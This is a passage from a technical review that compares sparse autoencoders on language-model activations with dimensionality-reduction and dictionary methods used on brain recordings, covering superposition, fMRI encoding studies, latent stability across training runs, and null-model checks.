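In Olshausen and Field's model, the data are images and the weights aᵢ stand for the neurons that encode them. An SAE applies the same idea to the activity of neurons or model units, which makes the result harder to check. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with recorded cells, but there is usually nothing similar to compare an SAE's latents with.

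### The sparse autoencoder in equations

For an activation vector x, an SAE calculates

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector uᵢ reads latent i out of the activity, and the dictionary direction vᵢ writes it back. They correspond to dPCA's decoder and encoder axes, respectively, but the names are reversed, because in an SAE the encoder is the part that reads. Training minimizes the average of

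‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖vᵢ‖

over many inputs. The length ‖vᵢ‖ is there for the same reason that sparse component analysis fixes the length of its loadings.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this version to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

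The penalty also makes active latents too small. If x lies exactly along one dictionary direction of length 1 with strength 1, the loss for a latent with value z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of z = 1. Shi and colleagues describe several variants that avoid this, for example by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size.

### Three features in a plane

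Take three feature directions at 120° to one another, as in the example from Cui and colleagues:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The activity is x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, and no feature value can be negative. The three directions add up to zero, so for any readout weights v,

v · w₁ + v · w₂ + v · w₃ = 0

A readout unaffected by features 2 and 3 is therefore also unaffected by feature 1, so dPCA can't fully demix them. Suppose an experiment includes all eight on/off combinations of the three features equally often. Without noise, dPCA's readout for feature 1 is along w₁, which gives f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2. Feature 1 contributes two-thirds of this component's variance, and no other direction in the plane gives it a larger share.

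An SAE with uᵢ = vᵢ = wᵢ and no biases starts from the same weighted sums but then applies a threshold.

| Feature values | Weighted sums | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the SAE recovers it exactly at any strength. When two are active and equally strong, the SAE identifies both but at half their strength, and if one is less than half as strong as the other, it misses the weaker one. When all three are equally strong, their contributions to the activity cancel, so no method can distinguish this from all three being off.

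When two features are active, we can still recover all three from x if we know that at least one is off. We multiply the weighted sums by 2/3 and subtract the smallest result from each, which gives 1, 1, 0 for the second row of the table. We need to know that one feature is off because adding the same amount to all three leaves x unchanged. The SAE can't recover the features this way with any choice of uᵢ and bᵢ, because feature 1 is active over 240° of the plane, and a latent with a single weighted sum and threshold can only be active on one side of a straight line.

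How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each readout then recovers the following share of a feature's variance.

| p | Best linear readout | Thresholded readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.995 |

Sparsity doesn't help the linear readout. A general bound from Shi and colleagues implies that for d uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, linear readouts recover at most m/d of the variance on average. With ten times as many features as dimensions, that limit is 10%. The thresholded readout is nearly perfect for rare features but does worse than the linear one when each feature is on half the time, as in a balanced experiment.

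### Which data suit which model?

| | Task subspaces | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Fewer than the neurons | Usually many more than the units |
| Labels | Needed for the fit | Not used in the fit; people name latents afterwards |
| Sparsity | Not assumed | Few latents active per input |
| Readout | Weighted sum | Weighted sum followed by a threshold |
| Orthogonality | Imposed on some axes, depending on the method | Impossible for all directions at once |
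| Unit of description | A subspace for each variable | A direction for each latent |

The difference in the last row affects how to interpret the output. The choice of axes within a dPCA stimulus subspace is only a convention, but each direction in an SAE is supposed to have a meaning of its own, so the SAE has to recover every direction correctly.

Task subspaces work well when an experiment changes only a few variables and presents every combination of their values. There are usually far more neurons than variables, so the signals don't have to overlap. The approach can't be extended to many features, because 20 binary features already have about a million combinations.

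A dictionary is better suited to natural input such as text or photographs, which may contain a very large number of features, each of them rare. But the dataset must be large enough to include the rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about ten times in ten million, and a typical neural recording has only hundreds or thousands of trials. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own latents.

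### Does low-dimensional activity mean few features?

Suppose an experiment varies features 1 and 2 but never presents feature 3. dPCA can then separate the two features perfectly, even though their directions are 120° apart. Its readout for feature 1 is (1, 1/√3), which gives 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, and held-out trials from the experiment would confirm the separation. But the same readout gives −1 for w₃, so if feature 3 appeared outside the experiment, it would look like a drop in feature 1.

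The experimental design also limits how many dimensions an analysis can find. At any one moment, the averages for C conditions span at most C − 1 dimensions after we subtract their mean. The vibration task has 12 conditions, so its averages span at most 11 dimensions, whatever else the neurons respond to. If the activity occupies far fewer dimensions than the design allows, that is evidence about how the population represents the task variables, but not about features that stayed constant throughout the experiment.

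Even with richer data, the number of dimensions in a subspace need not equal the number of features. The plane above holds three features in two dimensions, whereas reach direction is a single variable that can take up two dimensions. The size of a dictionary need not equal the number of features either, because researchers choose that size. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

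### A framework for sparse codes

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines results from three fields into one argument for why a sparse dictionary should recover something real, and applies it to both brains and artificial networks. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

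The first step is a theorem similar to Zhou and Klindt's. Under certain conditions, the activity y of a network trained to classify is a linear function of the features z:

y = Φz

The activity for two things together should then be the sum of the activities for each. Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's activity for an elephant to its activity for a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activity for a picture of both. Across ten examples, adding activities worked significantly better than a baseline, while adding the images' pixels did not. These examples show that additivity can occur, but they are too few to show how common it is.

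The second step is to recover z from y. If at most k of d features are active, compressed sensing shows that sparse optimization can succeed with a number of units on the order of

k log(d/k)

For 34 million features with 300 active, this is about 3,500, up to a constant factor. To handle every combination, a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as k², which would be 90,000 here. The guarantee holds for suitable directions, such as random ones, but not for the three in the plane, which cancel.

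It also assumes that Φ is known. When it isn't, sparse coding alternates between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those codes. An SAE replaces the search for codes with one quick calculation, so it can handle millions of latents but can miss the best code.

The third step is to check the result without knowing the true features. Klindt and colleagues assume that people find a true feature easier to interpret than a mixture, and propose measuring this with tasks such as finding the word that doesn't belong in a list. They cite a 2012 study of word representations in which a sparse, nonnegative method reached 92% precision on such a task, compared with 46% for a method closely related to PCA. The two methods predicted human behaviour and fMRI responses about equally well, so comparing their predictions would again not have shown which axes were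 better.

The argument has a gap between its first two steps, because the linearity theorem assumes as many units as features, whereas the recovery step applies to networks with fewer units than features. The 2025 version acknowledges this, and Zhou and Klindt's later result on compressed variables closes part of the gap. The assumption about interpretability is harder to defend, because a network might compute with quantities that people find hard to name, and the test would then favour the wrong axes.

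### When features aren't separate directions

Some variables can't be represented along a single dimension. Shi and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace of language models' activity. Changing the activity in that subspace changed the models' answers on two tasks. It is still disputed whether the circle is one feature, because correlated one-dimensional features could also produce it.

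The dictionary's three directions can reconstruct any point in the plane, including every point on a circle, with at most two active at a time. The fit would therefore be perfect even if the only variable were an angle and the three features didn't exist. If the features did exist and occurred one at a time, the points would lie on three rays instead of a circle, so the distribution of the data can help distinguish these cases when the reconstruction error doesn't. A task subspace describes an angle more naturally because its two axes don't need separate meanings.

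Features can also depend on one another. If features 1 and 2 always occur together with equal strength, the data contain only the direction w₁ + w₂, which equals −w₃. The sparsest dictionary has one latent for the pair, and more data of the same kind won't split it. A designed task has a clear advantage here, because the experimenter can present the two features separately. But merging features isn't always a mistake. In toy models that Shi and colleagues review, features that often occurred together overlapped in a way that helped the network reconstruct both.

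A third difficulty is that a sum of feature directions may leave out how the features are combined. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. Adding the directions for their colors and shapes gives the same result as for a red triangle and a blue square, so a network that distinguishes the two scenes must represent more than the sum. dPCA has an interaction part to represent combinations. A dictionary can give each combination its own latent, but 1,000 features would require about 500,000 latents for pairs alone.

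Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested how much such interactions matter in a language model. After training an SAE, Claflin predicted its remaining error from weighted sums of its latents and products of pairs of latents. This reduced the error by 23%, but the weighted sums accounted for 95.5% of the correction. When all the components were trained together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's output by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this to only 51.9%. These results suggest that most of what the SAE missed was still linear, although Claflin interprets them as evidence for a separate nonlinear code. Products of pairs are only one form of interaction, so others could matter more.

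## What have sparse dictionaries recovered from brain recordings?

Researchers apply sparse dictionaries to brain recordings in two ways. Some learn the dictionary from the neural activity itself, so its components describe patterns in that activity. Others learn it from the activations of an artificial model, then use the latents to predict how neurons or voxels respond to the same input. In the second approach, only the regression weights depend on the brain, so the dictionary would be the same even if the recordings were pure noise. The latents replace the task variables that an experimenter would otherwise supply.

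### Events and response shapes in single neurons

DUNL, the method of Tolooshams and colleagues, learns from neural activity. It describes one neuron on one trial as a baseline plus its responses to a few events:

g(μ(t)) = a + Σₖ Σ_τ hₖ(τ) · xₖ(t − τ)

Here μ is the neuron's expected activity, a is the baseline, and g is a function chosen to suit the data type, such as a logarithm for spike counts. Each kernel hₖ is a response shape. Its code xₖ is usually zero, and a nonzero value marks an event and gives the response's strength. seqNMF uses a similar sum, but its patterns span many neurons.

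An analyst who knew the response shapes (kernels) could find the codes through a series of small corrections. DUNL turns each correction into one layer of a neural network, a technique called algorithm unrolling, so the network's weights are the kernels.

This is useful for studying dopamine neurons. Their response to a reward combines a salience signal, which reflects how noticeable the event is, with a value signal, and the two overlap in time. Suppose the salience response in three successive time bins is (4, 2, 0) and the value response to a small reward is (0, 2, 3). The neuron's total response is (4, 4, 3). A reward worth three times as much gives (4, 8, 9). The code for value would triple from 1 to 3, but the total count rises only from 11 to 21 because it includes the same salience response both times.

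Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that DUNL separated salience and value in recordings of dopamine neurons. The codes also carried more information about reward size than activity measured in hand-chosen time windows. This is good evidence that the method extracts a useful value signal, but it doesn't determine how the response divides between salience and value. In the example, a salience kernel of (4, 4, 3) with value codes of 0 and 2 fits both responses equally well with fewer active codes. The correlation between value codes and reward size is the same in both solutions.

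DUNL also detected events in thalamic neurons during whisker stimulation, identified response patterns to odour pulses in olfactory cortex, and described dopamine signals across the striatum in a more naturalistic experiment. Experimenters can check the timing of detected events because they know when they delivered each stimulus. They have no similar way to check what the components mean, and Ba asks whether the components people label are the true ones.

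How much DUNL must infer from the data depends on what the analyst supplies. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* gave DUNL the times of the odour pulses and learned one kernel per neuron. In that setting, DUNL separates overlapping responses to successive pulses, but not responses to different variables.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on recordings

In *NLDisco: A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* (2025), Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina train sparse encoder-decoder networks on neural recordings and look for latents that match behavioural or environmental variables. The abstract reports that the method recovered the true features of a synthetic data set, but gives no results from real recordings. The synthetic test shows that the method can recover sparse features when they exist, but not that neural activity consists of them.

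In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders directly with older factorizations. They used fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which the studies of food selectivity also used, and decomposed each visual region separately. Each person had seen only about 10,000 images, so the researchers added a separate model's predicted responses to 120,000 more.

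They scored each pattern by how many of its most activating images showed the same concept, and adjusted the score for rare concepts. AI models had proposed the roughly 1,300 concepts and labelled the images. The table gives, for one participant, the percentage of concepts that at least one pattern matched with a score above 0.5.

| Method | Trained and scored on measured responses | Trained on both kinds, scored on measured | Trained and scored on both kinds |
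|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| PCA | 3.4 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Nonnegative factorization | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| ICA | 0.8 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5.6 | 5.6 | 15.7 |

The autoencoder did best with measured responses alone, but ICA did better once the predicted responses were added. The middle column is the most informative because it shows whether the extra training data helped explain real responses. That data helped ICA a lot but didn't help the autoencoder at all. The autoencoder improved only in the last column, where the patterns were also scored on predicted responses, which may reflect the features of the prediction model as much as those of the brain. Small differences in the table mean little, since even single voxels, which need no training, have slightly different scores in the first two columns.

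The autoencoder produced 8,858 interpretable patterns, compared with 226 for ICA. But ICA's patterns matched more concepts, so many of the autoencoder's patterns must have duplicated one another.

Wasserman and colleagues also varied the autoencoder's width and sparsity. With the strongest sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with four times as many latents as voxels matched 25.0% of the concepts on the images used for model selection, and one with half as many latents as voxels matched 22.0%. Without the penalty, the wider autoencoder matched 18.2%. Sparsity therefore mattered more than width, and these results give little evidence that voxel responses need an overcomplete dictionary.

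The researchers chose each pattern's concept using half of the images and scored it on the other half, which guards against chance matches but not against misleading labels. A pattern they describe as selective for surfing could instead respond to the sea, or to the posture of a person on a board. The food component also looked convincing in natural photographs until Fang and colleagues tested it with cut-out objects.

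### An autoencoder on a model of neural data

A dictionary can also describe a network trained on brain recordings. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, studied POYO+, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on calcium imaging of visual cortex from 256 mice to decode stimuli and behaviour. They expanded 64 of its internal signals into 192 latents and kept the 20 most active at a time.

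Passing the signals through the autoencoder reduced accuracy on the orientation and temporal frequency of moving gratings from about 45% to just above 40%. The latents were more selective than the transformer's own units, but a typical latent still responded to 40% of the combinations of orientation and frequency (about 16 of 40), compared with 90% for a typical unit.

Removing the latents tuned to one orientation mainly impaired decoding of that orientation. When the researchers removed latents associated with SST cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, accuracy at identifying recordings from those cells fell from 0.73 to 0.56. Accuracy for VIP cells, another inhibitory type, did not change significantly. Some latents carried information about both types, and Freeman and colleagues say this is why accuracy for SST cells didn't fall further.

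These interventions are good evidence about how POYO+ uses its signals, but weaker evidence about visual cortex. POYO+ was trained with labels to decode orientation, and the autoencoder was attached just before its output, so latents for orientation were unsurprising. The tuning maps also used the model's predictions of the stimulus instead of the stimulus itself. The result for cell types is more surprising, because POYO+ was never trained to identify them. Freeman and colleagues compared the latents only with the transformer's own units, so ICA on the same 64 signals might have worked equally well.

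### Language-model features as predictors

An encoding model predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus, usually by linear regression. When the stimulus is language, researchers often use a language model's activations as the features. These activations predict brain responses well, but superposition makes the regression weights hard to interpret.

For example, when the three feature directions are 120° apart, regression on the three feature values can use weights of 1, 0 and 0 to describe a voxel that responds only to feature 1, but no weighted sum of the activations can describe that voxel.

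*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) converts word embeddings, dense vectors that represent word meanings, into a larger set of sparse, nonnegative "concept atoms". The resulting Sparse Concept Encoding Model predicted fMRI responses to stories as well as dense models did, and it separated overlapping maps for time, space and number. Equal prediction doesn't establish whether the atoms are the right axes, so the separate maps need independent evidence.

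#### Sentences in a 7-tesla scanner

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Eight people had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution 7-tesla fMRI scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the latents over its tokens and added surprisal, which measures how unlikely the words are according to the language model and tends to be higher for sentences that are harder to process. They call the result an Augmented Sparse Encoding Model.

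The main autoencoder was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges its about 32,000 latents in five nested sets. The first 128 latents have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and each later set adds finer detail. For each voxel, one regression selected a few latents, 18 on average, and a second estimated their weights.

The Matryoshka latents predicted responses to held-out sentences almost as well as the model's 2,304 dense activations, and better than three earlier sets of interpretable features, including Zeng and Gallant's atoms. A standard autoencoder did somewhat worse. Surprisal alone did as well as any of the larger models for voxels that respond to hard sentences, but the latents clearly improved the prediction for voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences. This matches an earlier analysis of the same recordings that used principal components and human ratings.

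The choice of latents was stable for groups of voxels but not for single ones. When the researchers fitted each half of the sentences separately, how often each latent was chosen correlated between the halves at 0.87 for abstract voxels and 0.85 for concrete ones. For an individual voxel, the latents chosen in both halves were only a small fraction of those chosen in either half (0.24 for abstract voxels and 0.19 for concrete ones), so a list of latents does not reliably describe a single voxel.

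Averaging can also change what a latent measures. Two of the most frequently chosen latents respond only to the first token of a text, so their average over a sentence depends on how many tokens it has. All the sentences had the same number of words, and rare words split into more tokens, so these latents probably helped because their averages tracked word frequency.

The encoding models relied mostly on the first 128 latents, which predicted responses better than all the others combined. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain and the language model share their most general features. A simpler explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a voxel pools so many neurons that fine distinctions may average out. Another is that chance matches are much more likely when selecting from more than 30,000 latents than from 128, especially with only 160 training sentences per fold. The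 researchers confirmed that thousands of the finer latents were active in these sentences, so inactivity can't explain the difference.

#### Voxels tuned to people

Lepori and colleagues' new finding came from 20 voxels per participant that responded reliably to sentences but followed neither difficulty nor concreteness. Most of these 160 voxels were hard to predict, but 32 shared a set of latents related to people, including their relationships, emotions and actions.

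The researchers then fixed ten of these latents and searched 1,490 further voxels. These latents predicted 275 of the voxels well. Of those, 178, found in five of the eight participants, also used the latents in mostly the same directions as the original group. Of the 178, 143 (80%) lay in the usual location of the left temporoparietal junction, a region involved in reasoning about other people's thoughts. Only 23% of the well-predicted voxels that used the latents differently lay there.

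The group's location is the best evidence for it, because the search did not use anatomy. The evidence for the label "people" is weaker. The researchers chose the ten latents using all 200 sentences, then tested the further voxels on the same sentences, so the search doesn't show that the voxels respond to people in new sentences. Three participants did not clearly show the pattern, and nobody ran a separate task to locate the region in these participants. A direct test of the label would use new sentences that differ in whether they mention people, but not in difficulty or concreteness.

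### Controls and replication

None of the real recordings came with ground truth for the components. The three studies with the most detailed results relied on other checks.

| | Wasserman and colleagues | Freeman and colleagues | Lepori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reference | Known roles of visual regions | Stimuli and cell types | Earlier interpretations of some voxels |
| Comparison | PCA, ICA, nonnegative factorization, single voxels | The transformer's own units | Dense activations, surprisal, other interpretable features |
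| Control | Separate images for choosing and scoring concepts | Removal of selected latents | Latents from mismatched sentences |
| Replication | Other participants in the same data set | Several autoencoders on the same transformer | Eight participants; two more data sets for the language regions |

Lepori and colleagues also used two additional data sets with different people, weaker scanners and different material (1,000 written sentences and nine spoken stories). In both, the latents again improved on surprisal least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal lobe. This strongly supports the difference between language regions, but they didn't test the voxels tuned to people in these data sets. A related study, *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain–LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), reports results that generalize across English, Chinese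 and French.

Mismatched sentences are a weak null model because they remove every relation between the stimulus and the response. For dictionaries learned on recordings, a stricter test would train the same autoencoder on Gaussian surrogate data with the same covariances as the recordings. If the autoencoder reconstructed held-out surrogate data just as sparsely, the sparsity of the real codes would not be evidence of separate features.

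### Too few neurons and too few samples

Researchers can collect a language model's activations on as many tokens as they choose to run, without measurement noise. Brain recordings are noisy, and repeating a stimulus to reduce the noise leaves less time for new ones. In the sentence study, 600 presentations per person yielded 200 data points because of these repeats.

Suppose an autoencoder represents a brain region's 1,000 voxels with 4,000 latents, 20 of which are active per image. Over 10,000 images, each latent is active 50 times on average, so the autoencoder has to estimate that latent's 1,000 loadings from about 50 noisy responses.

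DUNL avoids much of this problem by estimating few values. In the odour study, a one-second kernel had 20 values, and the event times were known. Kempner Institute's *Study Introduces Innovative Method to Decode Complex Neural Data* says that DUNL performs well without large data sets. But estimating so few values depends on responses keeping the same shape from one event to the next.

The other studies got more data by predicting extra responses, pooling data from many animals through a transformer, or learning the dictionary from text. Each of these methods brings in the structure of an artificial model. For example, a dictionary learned from text can't reveal a feature that the brain represents but the language model doesn't.

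Recording responses to more stimuli would not make up for having too few neurons. Compressed-sensing theory estimates that recovering k active features out of d takes on the order of k log(d/k) neurons, even with a known dictionary and no noise. For 20 active features out of 10,000, that is about 124 neurons, up to a constant factor. Neither monkey in Zhou and Klindt's inferotemporal test contributed that many neurons.

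## Which lessons hold for the activations of artificial networks?

If a sparse dictionary of a language model's activations fails the checks that neuroscientists use, the cause is the method or its assumptions rather than noise or scarce data. Researchers have now tried most of these checks on sparse autoencoders, and the results depend heavily on which check they use.

### Do the same latents come back?

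Users of tensor component analysis (TCA) plot the similarity of solutions from different random starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made the equivalent comparison for autoencoders. They trained two, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The two were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then paired the latents one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

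Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, only 30% were. These figures are generous, because latents counted as shared at a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46° between them. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a single training run misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

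Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which only the 64 most active were kept for each token. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training data reduced this unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

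The unstable latents of different runs spanned similar subspaces, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation that placed 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 were recovered in nearly every run, but those in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. The data determined the plane but not the directions within it, much as demixed PCA determines a stimulus subspace but not its axes. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

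Removing unstable latents also hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their descriptions helped distinguish them too, since 39% mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Another way to repeat the fit is to change the size of the dictionary. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two dictionaries, one twice as large as the other, for a network trained on molecules. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a match in the larger one with a similarity above 0.9. In deeper layers, only 55–65% did, although the average similarity was still about 0.90.

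#### Remedies

The stability of the latents depends a lot on the type of autoencoder. In the GPT-2 study, an autoencoder with the older L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. An autoencoder that learns a separate threshold for each latent had 4% unstable latents, compared with 12% for TopK at the same explained variance (90%).

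*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations on their own, then successively larger groups starting from the first latent. Other proposals tie the dictionary directions to the data or train on text that the model itself generated. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most. After brief retraining, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Its latents were necessarily more stable because the researchers had selected them for stability.

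*Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritise consistency across runs, and connects it to the theorems on unique dictionaries. Consistency is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't show that the latents are right, because an L1 penalty favours merging the dog direction into a "labrador" latent in every run.

Latents that vary between runs can still be useful, because a summary over many of them can be more trustworthy than any one. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics and found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different runs. Yet its measure of how narrowly causal effects are localized was stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained.

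### Can the scores tell a trained network from a random one?

Surrogate data can serve as a null model for neural recordings, while for an artificial network, researchers can keep the architecture and input text and randomize the weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well. Their latents also had similar automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description. A likely reason is that a random network's activations still encode the input word, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

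Other scores separate the two cases clearly. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues examined transformers trained on the moves of chess games. Researchers know the true state of the board in these games. "Coverage" measures how well single latents classify properties of the board, and "board reconstruction" measures how well highly precise latents predict those properties in new games.

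| Score | Trained transformer | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | High | Similar in many settings |
| Chess: coverage | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess: board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Share of latents that recur across runs (GPT-2) | Large | Small |

Even the chess scores needed a further control. The board reconstruction score at the first layer was 0.52, although probes found little information about the board there. The score fell to 0.01 once the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, because those pieces are easy to guess.

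Another null model replaces the activations with Gaussian data of the same dimension. Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows and fitted a power law plus a constant. The exponent was about −0.26 for GPT-2 and −0.04 for the Gaussian data, so a tenfold larger dictionary would cut the reducible error, the part above the constant, by about 45% in GPT-2 but only about 9% in the control. This is good evidence that the activations have structure a dictionary can exploit, but because the control matches only their dimension, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from their covariance.

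#### Randomizing the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained transformer and randomized parts of the autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B, they froze either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values, or they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more. This "soft-frozen" version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. When a classifier could use only one latent to detect a concept, completely frozen directions did as well as trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

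Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but their soft-frozen baseline is far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given feature. The completely frozen versions are the better null model, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction, so the results are stronger evidence against some of the scores than against the dictionaries. In one comparison, the completely frozen versions explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the fully trained autoencoder.

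### How do latents compare with labels?

Demixed PCA isolates the stimulus by averaging over decisions and subtracting the overall mean. Makelov and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary for GPT-2 small in nearly the same way, as Shi and colleagues describe. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and earlier work had established which attributes of the sentence the model uses. For attribute value v, the dictionary direction is

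mean activation when the attribute is v − overall mean activation

Adding one offset per attribute to the overall mean approximates the activation. These offsets form a supervised dictionary that preserved the model's behaviour on the task, and removing the dictionary's contribution disrupted that behaviour. Editing two of its entries could also reproduce the effect of inserting an activation from a different sentence.

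Autoencoders trained only on sentences from this task performed nearly as well as the supervised dictionary, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders trained on general text, because they take more compute to train and the researchers tuned them less.

Linear probes, which are regressions from activations to a label, scored 0.98 on both measures in the chess models, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the autoencoders. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in each of four conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the data. Adding latents to a set of standard methods didn't consistently help either. Wu and colleagues found the same year that autoencoders weren't competitive with simpler methods for detecting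 concepts or steering the model's output. Latents do detect concepts better than single neurons and principal components, but these are weak baselines when labels are available.

The main defence of autoencoders is that they can discover new concepts, whereas a probe can only find a concept that someone has already named. Shi and colleagues also point out that poor performance in an application doesn't settle whether a latent corresponds to a feature. The defence is fair, and voxel decomposition is a good precedent, since it found a food response that nobody had been looking for. But when a latent suggests a new concept, researchers still need to test it by labelling new examples of the concept, including unusual ones, and checking whether the latent responds. The food component failed such a test when the food appeared on a plain background. Being easy to describe is not enough, because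 latents from random networks are often easy to describe too.

### What happens when the features are known?

Korznikov and colleagues also simulated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity to it above 0.8. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, with one finding only 3, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

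When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other methods recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

This test is demanding because the compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed, k log(d/k), is about 100 for 20 active features out of 3,200, and only 100 dimensions are available. However, TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the directions were recoverable and the other designs failed because of their own limitations. I also hesitate to call the reconstruction good.

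The simulated data contained no noise, so the true features would have explained all of the variance, and explaining only 67% was a sign of failure. With a real model, nobody knows how much of the variance the true features would explain, so a researcher could not tell from the same figure that something was wrong.

#### Better codes, but not always better features

Most autoencoders compute all the latents in one step, which causes errors when feature directions overlap. For example, if three directions are 120° apart and two features are active at strength 1, one-step encoding gives each active feature a value of 0.5. Matching pursuit instead picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains. In the same example, it gives the first feature 0.5, gives the second 0.75, then raises the first to 0.875. With more steps, both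 values approach 1.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder on this principle and tested it on images of handwritten digits. It reconstructed the images better than four one-step designs, which tended to learn nearly perpendicular directions. The digits have no known true features to check the learned ones against. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features, on which encoders of this kind reconstructed well but scored poorly on the features. The encoders used the overlap between the true directions to reduce reconstruction error without recovering those directions.

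#### When a specific latent takes over

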